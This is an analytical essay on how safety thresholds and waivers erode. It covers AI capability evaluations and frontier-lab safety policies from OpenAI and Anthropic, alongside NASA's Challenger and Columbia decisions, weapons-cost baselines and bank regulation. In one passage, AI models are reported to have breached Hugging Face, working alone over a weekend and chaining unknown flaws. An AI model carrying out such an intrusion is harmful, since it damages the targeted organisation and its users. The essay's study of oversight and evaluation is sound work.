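### Tests that no longer separate models

A capability test is useful for a threshold only if models below the line tend to fail it and models above it tend to pass. It becomes saturated when nearly every new model passes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), every model compared scored above the median expert's 22.1% on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. A pass mark at that level could no longer distinguish among those models. On a different test, about laboratory protocols, none of them reached the median expert's 42%, so anyone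 deciding how dangerous the models were had to weigh one result against the other.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had a more basic limitation. The company used three: professional hacking puzzles, a set of known flaws in web applications called CVE-Bench, and attacks on a simulated network. It considered success on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests lack features of real attacks, such as defenders who notice and respond. Failing any one test could therefore rule out a High rating, but when a model passed all three, the decision depended on judgement.

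GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for a High rating. But on CVE-Bench, the test associated with consistency, the predecessor scored 87% and the new model 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if both models took the same set, they differed by about three attempts out of 102, a gap that chance alone would often produce. The two models did equally well on the hacking puzzles. The simulated network may have separated them more clearly, but the other two tests showed little difference between the predecessor, which OpenAI had cleared, and the new model, which it could not clear.

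The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership had reviewed the earlier models' results, along with other evidence, before deciding that those models were not High. Considering other evidence is reasonable, since a three-point difference on a flawed test shouldn't settle the matter, but it also returns the decision to the people who would be burdened by a High rating. Anthropic reached a similar position with its own threshold for automated research.

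Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, and OpenAI has repeatedly added scenarios to its simulated network and removed trivial puzzles. A harder test restores some separation, but it also lets the company set a new pass mark when it already has a good idea of how its current models will score. The company can reduce the temptation to set a lenient one by fixing the pass mark before testing a new model. It should also run older models on the new test so that outsiders can see whether the standard has moved.

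The way testers score refusals can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. In one of the biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts such responses as successes. This is a good rule because otherwise a company could lower a model's measured danger by training it to refuse, and an attacker who got around the refusals would still have access to the knowledge.

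### Treating doubt as a crossing

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it "cannot rule out" that level. This practice reverses the incentive to stay ignorant. Under this rule, the company in the earlier example must add safeguards unless a test shows they are unnecessary. Testing lowers its expected payment from 10, the price of the safeguards, to 4.

The saving depends on tests that can clear a safe model. If a test gives a clear answer only half the time, testing costs the company 7.5 on average, because the company avoids the safeguards in only 35% of cases. If a test could clear a model less than 10% of the time, the company would do better to add the safeguards and skip the test. Doing so would be safe at the current level, but the company would learn less about how close the model was to the next level.

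OpenAI followed the same practice with Astra at the Critical level, where it is much more burdensome. If the company had waited for the formal designation, the restrictions on Astra work would have come more than three weeks later. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber abilities before release.

"Cannot rule out" is still a discretionary standard. OpenAI doesn't say how unlikely a capability must be to count as ruled out, and a 2% chance and a 20% chance call for different decisions. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could decide that weak evidence was enough to rule the capability out. It would help to set a probability threshold in advance and have several people separately estimate the capability's probability before they discuss the case. The estimates would be rough, but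 a record of them would show whether the company was growing more willing to dismiss the same degree of doubt.

If the practice spreads to most new models, the label will also become less informative. OpenAI already routinely treats its recent models as High in biology. This does little harm as long as the safeguards remain strong, but the important question is then whether they are strong enough, and OpenAI judges that too.

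### The July dispute over the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is harder to assess. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The unreleased model's rating mattered because a Critical rating would have required safeguards even during development.

Critics argued that it had already reached that level. Counsel at Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the model had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. He pointed out that the system had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's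 specific questions.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't establish that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, since it involved only one company. But under OpenAI's definition, a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets given only a general goal. The breach is better evidence of this second ability, though it's debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new. It's also unclear how much each model contributed. The framework rates models individually, so it has no obvious way to rate two models that can do together what neither can do alone.

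The public facts therefore seem to make it difficult to rule out that the unreleased model was Critical, though they don't prove that it was. Being unable to rule out Critical was the standard OpenAI applied to Astra 17 days after it disclosed the breach. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI said that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", at High, and that Astra had not taken part in the attack. It didn't name the unreleased model that had. OpenAI may have had good evidence that this model was below Critical, such as repeated failures on other hardened targets, but outsiders would need to see that evidence to judge whether OpenAI was consistent. OpenAI had promised to take the incident to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee after completing its own review.

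A second dispute concerned the people who do the measuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. According to the report, OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job, and the report said OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market flotation.

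"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin noted that the division of responsibilities was not in dispute, so the disagreement is mainly about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

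Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture. That could matter when a danger spans two subjects, or when a specialist works inside a product group that wants a quick answer. But specialists placed in existing teams may learn about a new model sooner, and a common head of safety can combine their findings. OpenAI still declared Astra Critical about a month after the reported change. However, Astra came under intense public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence about how the new arrangement will handle a borderline model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

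## Exceptions that become routine

Even when a review correctly identifies and measures a danger, it changes nothing if the organisation then grants itself a waiver. The first waiver is often reasonable, because the applicants have to justify the departure from the rule on technical grounds. If nothing bad happens, the next applicants can also cite the first waiver, so their case looks stronger although nobody has learned much. By the sixth request, a manager who refuses has to explain what has changed or admit that the first five decisions were mistakes. The requirement may gradually stop preventing anything, even if everyone follows the waiver procedure correctly.

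### The booster seals

The best-documented case is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. As damage to the rings grew, both organisations increased the amount they considered acceptable.

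| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned off the first ring in a field joint (between two segments) | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint | Managers accepted the possibility of more |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Hot gas had passed the first ring in two field joints | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
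| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and the second was eroding | A launch constraint, waived for the next six flights |

NASA had originally classed the joint as having a backup, because the second ring was supposed to seal if the first one failed. In December 1982 managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, accepted that pressure could bend the joint open and leave the second ring useless. They reclassified the joint as a part whose single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. A headquarters official signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied any connection. In later reviews, managers still cited the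 second ring as a backup, although NASA had needed the waiver because the ring wasn't a reliable backup.

The limit for acceptable damage came from a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test. That left a margin of about 5%. The nozzle ring from April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, more than the calculated maximum, because the calculation assumed that the first ring would seal and this one hadn't.

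In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, this blocked launches until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to think it wouldn't occur on the next flight. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and he did for six flights in a row. He argued that a leak test at higher pressure would now expose any ring that couldn't seal. However, the test also blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. After Marshall adopted the higher pressure for nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 56% to 88%.

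The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger failed at a field joint, so a seventh waiver did not directly cause the accident. However, Marshall had used the same kind of analysis to justify flying with both joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that once the analysis had failed for one joint, it should have been suspect for the other.

NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the Rogers Commission found that the responsible managers at the two levels above Mulloy knew about neither the constraint nor the six waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol, which was still looking for a fix, asked Marshall to close the problem. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, which Mulloy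 later called an error. Challenger flew five days later without a recorded waiver.

### The last evening

On 27 January forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In a bench test at 50°F, an O-ring that had lost contact with the metal still hadn't regained it after ten minutes.

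Mulloy rejected the recommendation during a conference call. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching.

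Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, told the Rogers Commission the same. Nobody had flown in such cold, so any evidence about it was bound to be incomplete. Reversing the burden of proof turned that gap in the evidence from a reason to wait into a reason to launch. Repeated exceptions encourage this reversal because they make it normal to fly with a known fault, so that a decision to stop needs a justification.

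### A gamble or a gradual change of standard

The simplest explanation is that managers knew the danger and took a chance. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, with NASA lowering its standards a little after each flight that returned safely.

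The sociologist Diane Vaughan also began by looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that they complied with NASA's rules. Members of the Challenger commission had thought that "waiving" a requirement meant ignoring it, but it was a formal procedure. Vaughan later summarised her account by saying that technical experts "defined risk away" by repeatedly treating anomalies as normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

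The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sided with Vaughan. It objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die, whereas each decision to fly seemed correct to NASA managers when they made it. But according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing this objection, so it is not independent support for her view.

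Vaughan's account fits the years before mid-1985 better than the gambling account does. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, and it is hard to call a risk a reckless gamble if the later dissenters accepted it too. Her account is less convincing for the last six months before the launch. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life". The commission judged that a briefing at NASA headquarters that August had been detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. By then several managers knew the important facts, even if they had become used to them.

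If managers were gambling, NASA could replace them with more careful people. That would probably not help if standards had drifted, because the replacements would inherit the same precedents and likely reason from them in the same way.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence. The tank wasn't supposed to shed foam, but foam had come off one part of it on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. After the first incident, engineers decided the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and they treated later strikes as evidence that it was behaving as predicted. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower classification than the earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action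 until after Columbia's flight.

During that flight, managers again expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, rather than requiring proof that it was safe. They also refused the engineers' request for images that might have shown the danger. In one respect the drift had gone further than before Challenger, since the board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam.

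### What a clean record is worth

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, so managers could point to 24 earlier flights without a loss. If the chance of losing a shuttle is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24, which falls to 5% when p is about 11.7%. At 95% confidence, the record was therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or one flight in eight or nine. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%.

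Safe flights are some evidence that the risk is low, but signs of damage can offset much of that evidence. In an invented example, a manager thinks the chance of losing a flight is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which makes the average risk 5.5%. After 24 safe flights, the probability that the true figure is 10% falls to about 9%, and the risk on the next flight falls to 1.8%. Engineers then find damage that is five times as likely if the true figure is 10%. The probability of the higher figure rises to about 34% and the risk on the next flight to 4%, so this one warning reverses more than half of the reduction in estimated risk from 24 safe flights. The example illustrates the mistake of counting safe returns while paying little attention to the condition of the returning vehicles.

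A clean record is also weak evidence about conditions it doesn't cover. No shuttle had flown with a joint colder than 53°F, and Challenger's was at 31°F. Data from earlier flights did link damage to temperature, but on the evening before the launch managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Field joints had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 of those at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the 7 damaged flights would include all 4 of the coldest was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern was strong enough to justify a delay.

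### Beyond the disasters

Challenger and Columbia are a biased sample, because investigators studied them after people had died. Many organisations may renew waivers just as often and never have an accident, in some cases because the original judgement was right. Both accidents also happened in the same NASA programme. It is hard to tell how far earlier escapes led its managers to accept more risk, because they may have had other reasons for their confidence.

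NASA did not normalize every fault. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked balls in the rods that supported propellant lines. Engineers could see clearly how those faults might destroy a shuttle. Normalization therefore seems most likely when damage is frequent, its link to disaster is uncertain and each incident looks minor.

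A better test would follow every waiver from the day it was granted, whatever happened afterwards, and record the renewals, the reasons given and any later damage. No published study appears to do this, and the closest substitute is a set of counts. In Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005), the newspaper Florida Today put the number of waivers for critical systems at 1,672 when Columbia launched, twice as many as at Challenger's last launch. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from a purge after the Challenger accident, so some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search for faults rather than steady accumulation.

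After the Columbia accident, NASA reviewed every known departure from the shuttle's requirements and cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the eliminated waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew. The total had therefore been a poor measure of danger, but the unnecessary waivers had made the serious ones harder to find.

### Rules for waivers

Waivers should expire, so that someone has to look at the evidence again. When Columbia launched, more than 36% of the waivers for the shuttle's most critical parts had gone ten years without a review. NASA's later purge is good evidence that forced re-examination removes obsolete waivers, but not that it makes flights safer. Mulloy's constraint shows the risk of relying on expiry alone. He had to waive it separately for each flight, so each waiver in effect expired within weeks, and he renewed it himself.

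A renewal should therefore require new evidence beyond the absence of an accident. The first waiver should also state the expected damage and lapse automatically if actual damage exceeds it. Under a written limit of 0.090 inches for every joint, permission to fly would have lapsed after engineers measured 0.171 inches, and resuming flights would have required a new case that also covered the field joints.

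A second safeguard is to count consecutive waivers and send the decision to a more senior manager when they reach a set number. With a limit of two, the third flight under the constraint, in October 1985, would have needed that manager's approval, almost four months before Challenger. But the rule requiring Marshall to report constraints failed because a launch could proceed without anyone checking that Marshall had complied. The count would have to be part of the launch paperwork, so that a missing signature stopped the countdown. Escalation also only helps if the senior manager hears the objections. The August briefing at headquarters described the erosion in detail but included advice that flying was safe, and flights continued.

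The third remedy is to have someone outside the programme approve waivers. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call on the eve of Challenger's launch. Safety staff did attend the important meetings during Columbia's flight, but they said little, and their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for funding. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the Columbia accident, told Warwick, a reporter for Flight International, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent engineering authority with control over all technical requirements and waivers.

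There is little direct evidence of how well such an authority works. Advice from outsiders is weaker than a veto. According to Spaceflight Now, an independent panel concluded in the summer of 2005 that NASA had not fully carried out the three most critical recommendations for resuming flights, including eliminating foam debris. NASA launched Discovery anyway, and a large piece of foam came off the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but this time NASA did not take that as reassurance, and it stopped flights for almost a year.

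The shuttle flew 22 times without a loss between the Columbia accident and its retirement in 2011. By the same calculation as before, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%, so it can't confirm that the reforms worked.

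## Changing the threshold as it comes near

An organisation that grants itself waivers at least leaves a record of them. If it changes the rule instead, the same activity becomes compliant and needs no waiver. The party bound by a threshold can sometimes change it alone, but in other cases it has to persuade a legislature.

Some changes to a threshold are improvements, because the people who set it usually know less about the danger than the people who apply it a few years later. But a threshold tends to attract attention only when something is about to cross it. Its critics then have both the best evidence that it is wrong and the strongest motive to say so, which makes it hard to tell an honest correction from an attempt to avoid the review.

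### Resetting the baseline on weapons costs

The Nunn-McCurdy provision, a 1982 US law on weapons costs, protects budgets rather than people, but it has a long record of thresholds that moved. It compares a major weapon's cost per unit with a baseline estimate that the Defense Department itself sets. If the cost rises 15% above the baseline, the department must notify Congress. If it rises 25%, the breach is critical and the Secretary of Defense must justify continuing the programme.

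The department could also replace the baseline with a newer, higher one, and programmes avoided breaches this way. Suppose a missile has a baseline of $100 million, its cost grows by 14% a year, and the department resets the baseline every year.

| Year | Cost ($ million) | Above current baseline | Above original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 130 | 14% | just under 30% |
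| 3 | 148 | 14% | 48% |
| 4 | 169 | 14% | 69% |

The missile now costs 69% more than planned and has never breached the rule. In a law signed in January 2006, Congress kept the test against the current baseline and added a second test against the original one, with notification at 30% cost growth and a critical breach at 50%. Under the second test, Congress would be notified about the missile in year 3, and the critical breach would come in year 4. The department may revise the original baseline only after a critical breach.

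A ban on all resets would have been too strict, since some cost growth comes from a change of plan. The Zumwalt destroyer had a critical breach in 2010 mainly because the Navy had cut the order to three ships, which spread the development costs over fewer ships.

In 2009 Congress also made termination the default after a critical breach. To save a programme, the Secretary must certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than whatever will lose funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. A programme that survives loses its latest development approval and must obtain it again.

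Few programmes have ended this way. In 2011 GAO counted 74 breaches since 1997, 39 of them critical, by 47 programmes. The department cancelled a naval missile defence system in 2001, an army helicopter in 2008, a presidential helicopter in 2009 and a military radio in 2011, but it has certified most of the others. The 2009 reform brought no obvious rise in cancellations, probably because the Secretary usually still wants the weapon and can find that it is essential.

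The most prominent recent case is the Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that its unit cost had risen at least 37% above the baseline. That July the department certified the programme at an estimated $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate, withdrew its development approval and ordered a restructuring. Because the baseline was fixed, the department had to admit the overrun and redo the plan, but the programme continued. The critical breach also allows the department to set a new original baseline.

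### Raising the size at which a bank counts as large

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests and requirements to hold cash or assets they could sell quickly. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter ones for most of those banks.

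Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets. It had about $51 billion at the end of 2017, a few months before the law changed, and $211 billion at the end of 2021, which was four times the old threshold but still below the new one. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

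The Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, that April. The review blamed the bank's managers for mishandling basic risks, and supervisors for seeing the problems late and not forcing the bank to fix them. It also concluded that the Fed's response to the 2018 law and a shift in its supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

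Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, objected that one board member had produced the review without the others' involvement, and she wanted an independent inquiry. Defenders of the 2018 law also had a substantive objection, that the old standards might have missed the bank's main weakness. The bank had bought long-dated government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The liquidity rule counted such bonds as liquid, and the Fed's stress tests in those years mostly assumed a recession with low rates.

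The shortfall is good evidence against part of this. Supervisors would have seen the bank miss a liquidity requirement in December and would have had to respond three months before the run. But filling a 17% gap would hardly have saved a bank that lost $42 billion in a day. The higher threshold probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

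### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Congress had no weapon or bank of its own to protect, but a company that writes its own safety framework can revise the threshold that constrains it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The commitment that later caused the most trouble was in the first version, from September 2023. As thezvi quotes it, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures.

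| Version | Dropped or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests specified in advance; full evaluations every three months (now six); automatic safeguards for models able to copy themselves and operate alone | A threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A promise to define the next safety level's tests before reaching it | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; a second threshold for AI research |
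| 2.2 (May 2025) | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The promise to pause; security against states as a company commitment | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; promises that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April and May 2026) | Parts of the biological weapons threshold | Clearer definitions; more powers for an outside trust |
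| 3.4 (July 2026) | Parts of the AI research threshold; access to unredacted risk reports for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 people) | Public notice of redactions |

Some of the early loosening had sensible reasons but followed a failure to comply. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, a trivial delay, and that some tests did not establish the safety margin the policy called for. Version 2.0 relaxed both requirements. It doubled the interval between evaluations because the short interval had led to rushed tests, and it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because nobody could estimate the margin with confidence.

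The change in version 2.2 came closer to the release of a particular model. Under earlier versions, the ASL-3 security standard had to stop theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made this argument long before May, and published it when the old wording was about to apply.

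### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before Version 3.0, the company started from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

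Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps only narrow promises to delay highly capable models. The company will delay such a model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections for current models, so the revision removed only future safeguards.

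Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before" it reached the higher levels. This is true of the highest ones, but only just. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defence of the change by the Anthropic employee who led it, says the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those levels within two years. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year. The claim is weaker for AI R&D-4, the lower threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 abolished that threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was getting hard to rule out. The new version also removed the company's duty to argue that it had mitigated the risks of a model at that level.

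Anthropic reached the higher threshold in less than two years. On 10 November 2026, it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The company had dropped the promise to pause eight and a half months earlier.

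The difference in consequences is large. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at roughly this level of capability, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development work, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour and public reports on the results. The old requirement depended on what a model could do, though, so it might not have applied yet. Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says with some uncertainty that the model has not met the threshold.

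### The July rewording

Anthropic had last rewritten this threshold on 8 July. It requires AI progress at double the baseline rate, or two years' progress in one. If models normally become 9 times as capable a year by some measure, a doubled rate would make them 81 times (9 × 9) as capable. Anthropic specified in the July changelog that the threshold is not met if progress this year is no faster than last year but would have been half as fast without AI tools. AI has doubled the rate in one sense in that case, but the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating.

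This is a reasonable reading of what the threshold is for. But Anthropic adjusted the definition a week before 15 July, the end of the period covered by its August risk report. METR later reviewed that report and calculated from its unredacted figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, which is within 2% of the threshold. Zinner reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

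If the rewording was an attempt to avoid the threshold, it failed within four months, when Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, although it could have waited for firmer data. A company trying to avoid a threshold does not usually do that. But declaring the threshold met had also become much less burdensome, which fits the incentive Anthropic described when it dropped the promise to pause.

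The May change to the biological weapons threshold is hard to classify as looser or stricter because it reduced the harm required but raised the ability required. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, a model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. A model that helps a team a great deal without replacing its specialist is therefore less likely to count.

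### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics' best argument is that people relied on the commitment. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to do otherwise. He added that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise. If so, Anthropic gained staff and goodwill from a commitment that it dropped before having to honor it, as the cost model predicts.

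thezvi, who makes a similar case, agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking the policy later. He also accepts that pausing merely because the company had once said it would makes little sense. His complaint is that a good reason for breaking a promise does not cancel the cost of having broken it, and that other companies will now find it easier to treat competition as an excuse.

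Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revision and that METR's original proposal for such policies included escape clauses. He accepts that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. But he thinks binding promises about a fast-changing technology often require the wrong thing. Staff then comply only with the wording of requirements they consider unreasonable, and safety work loses support inside the company. He says the ASL-3 standard worked well because it was demanding but achievable, and that it led Anthropic to build better defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. The next level, he says, felt so far out of reach that it created little urgency.

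He also warns that if people treat every loosening as dishonourable, companies will promise less from the start, and says he would have done so himself. This is his strongest point, but a less ambitious promise would not necessarily have been worse. Employees and legislators can plan around a modest commitment that the company keeps, but they may postpone other protections if they rely on a more ambitious one that it later drops under pressure.

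Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and that an openly weaker policy was better than one the company would not follow. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

Anthropic has since done some of what it promised in exchange. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed its goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It has also slowed down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next frontier model. The company had raised the standards it required before training and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic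 pushes next AI model to January*. thezvi had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an extended and costly pause. Six weeks is costly when leading American companies are only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

### OpenAI's clause and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote an exception in advance into its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which lets it lower its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which let the company act when a rival was only about to cross a threshold.

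The weak part of the clause is the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival. If the least careful developer's safeguards rate 2 on some scale and OpenAI's rate 10, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. OpenAI must also judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, but it is easy to argue that one more dangerous model adds little to an existing risk. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

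The rewrite of OpenAI's framework is a broader change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported it on 18 August, 12 days after OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra Critical under the old version and does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November.

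The new framework will show whether OpenAI has turned its tighter practices since July, such as a safety review before each new stage, into requirements that it can't drop without an announcement. It will also show whether OpenAI still requires development to halt at the Critical threshold.

### Four tests of a revision

Four questions help to separate a correction from an escape:

- **Timing.** Did the party make the change before it had a case near the old threshold?
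- **Published reasons.** Did it publish reasons before the change took effect, in enough detail for someone to show that they were wrong?
- **Independent approval.** Did someone who would not have paid for keeping the old threshold have to agree?
- **Compensating safeguards.** Did the change add protection against the same danger, and is that protection binding?

| Revision | Timing | Published reasons | Independent approval | Compensating safeguards |
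|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons baselines reset before 2006 | Poor | Partial | None | None |
| Bank threshold, 2018 | Poor | Good | Good, on paper | Weak |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Poor | Brief | Partial | None |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Mixed | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Poor | Good | Partial | Small |
| OpenAI's clause, if used | Poor | Required | None required | Partial |
| OpenAI's rewrite | Poor | Pending | Pending | Some in practice |

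Most of these revisions fail the timing test, but timing is the weakest evidence taken alone, because people rarely look hard at a threshold until something is near it. Revisions that fail should get closer scrutiny on the other three tests. Version 2.2 does badly. It removed a protection a few days before that protection would have applied, added nothing in its place, and gave a short explanation.

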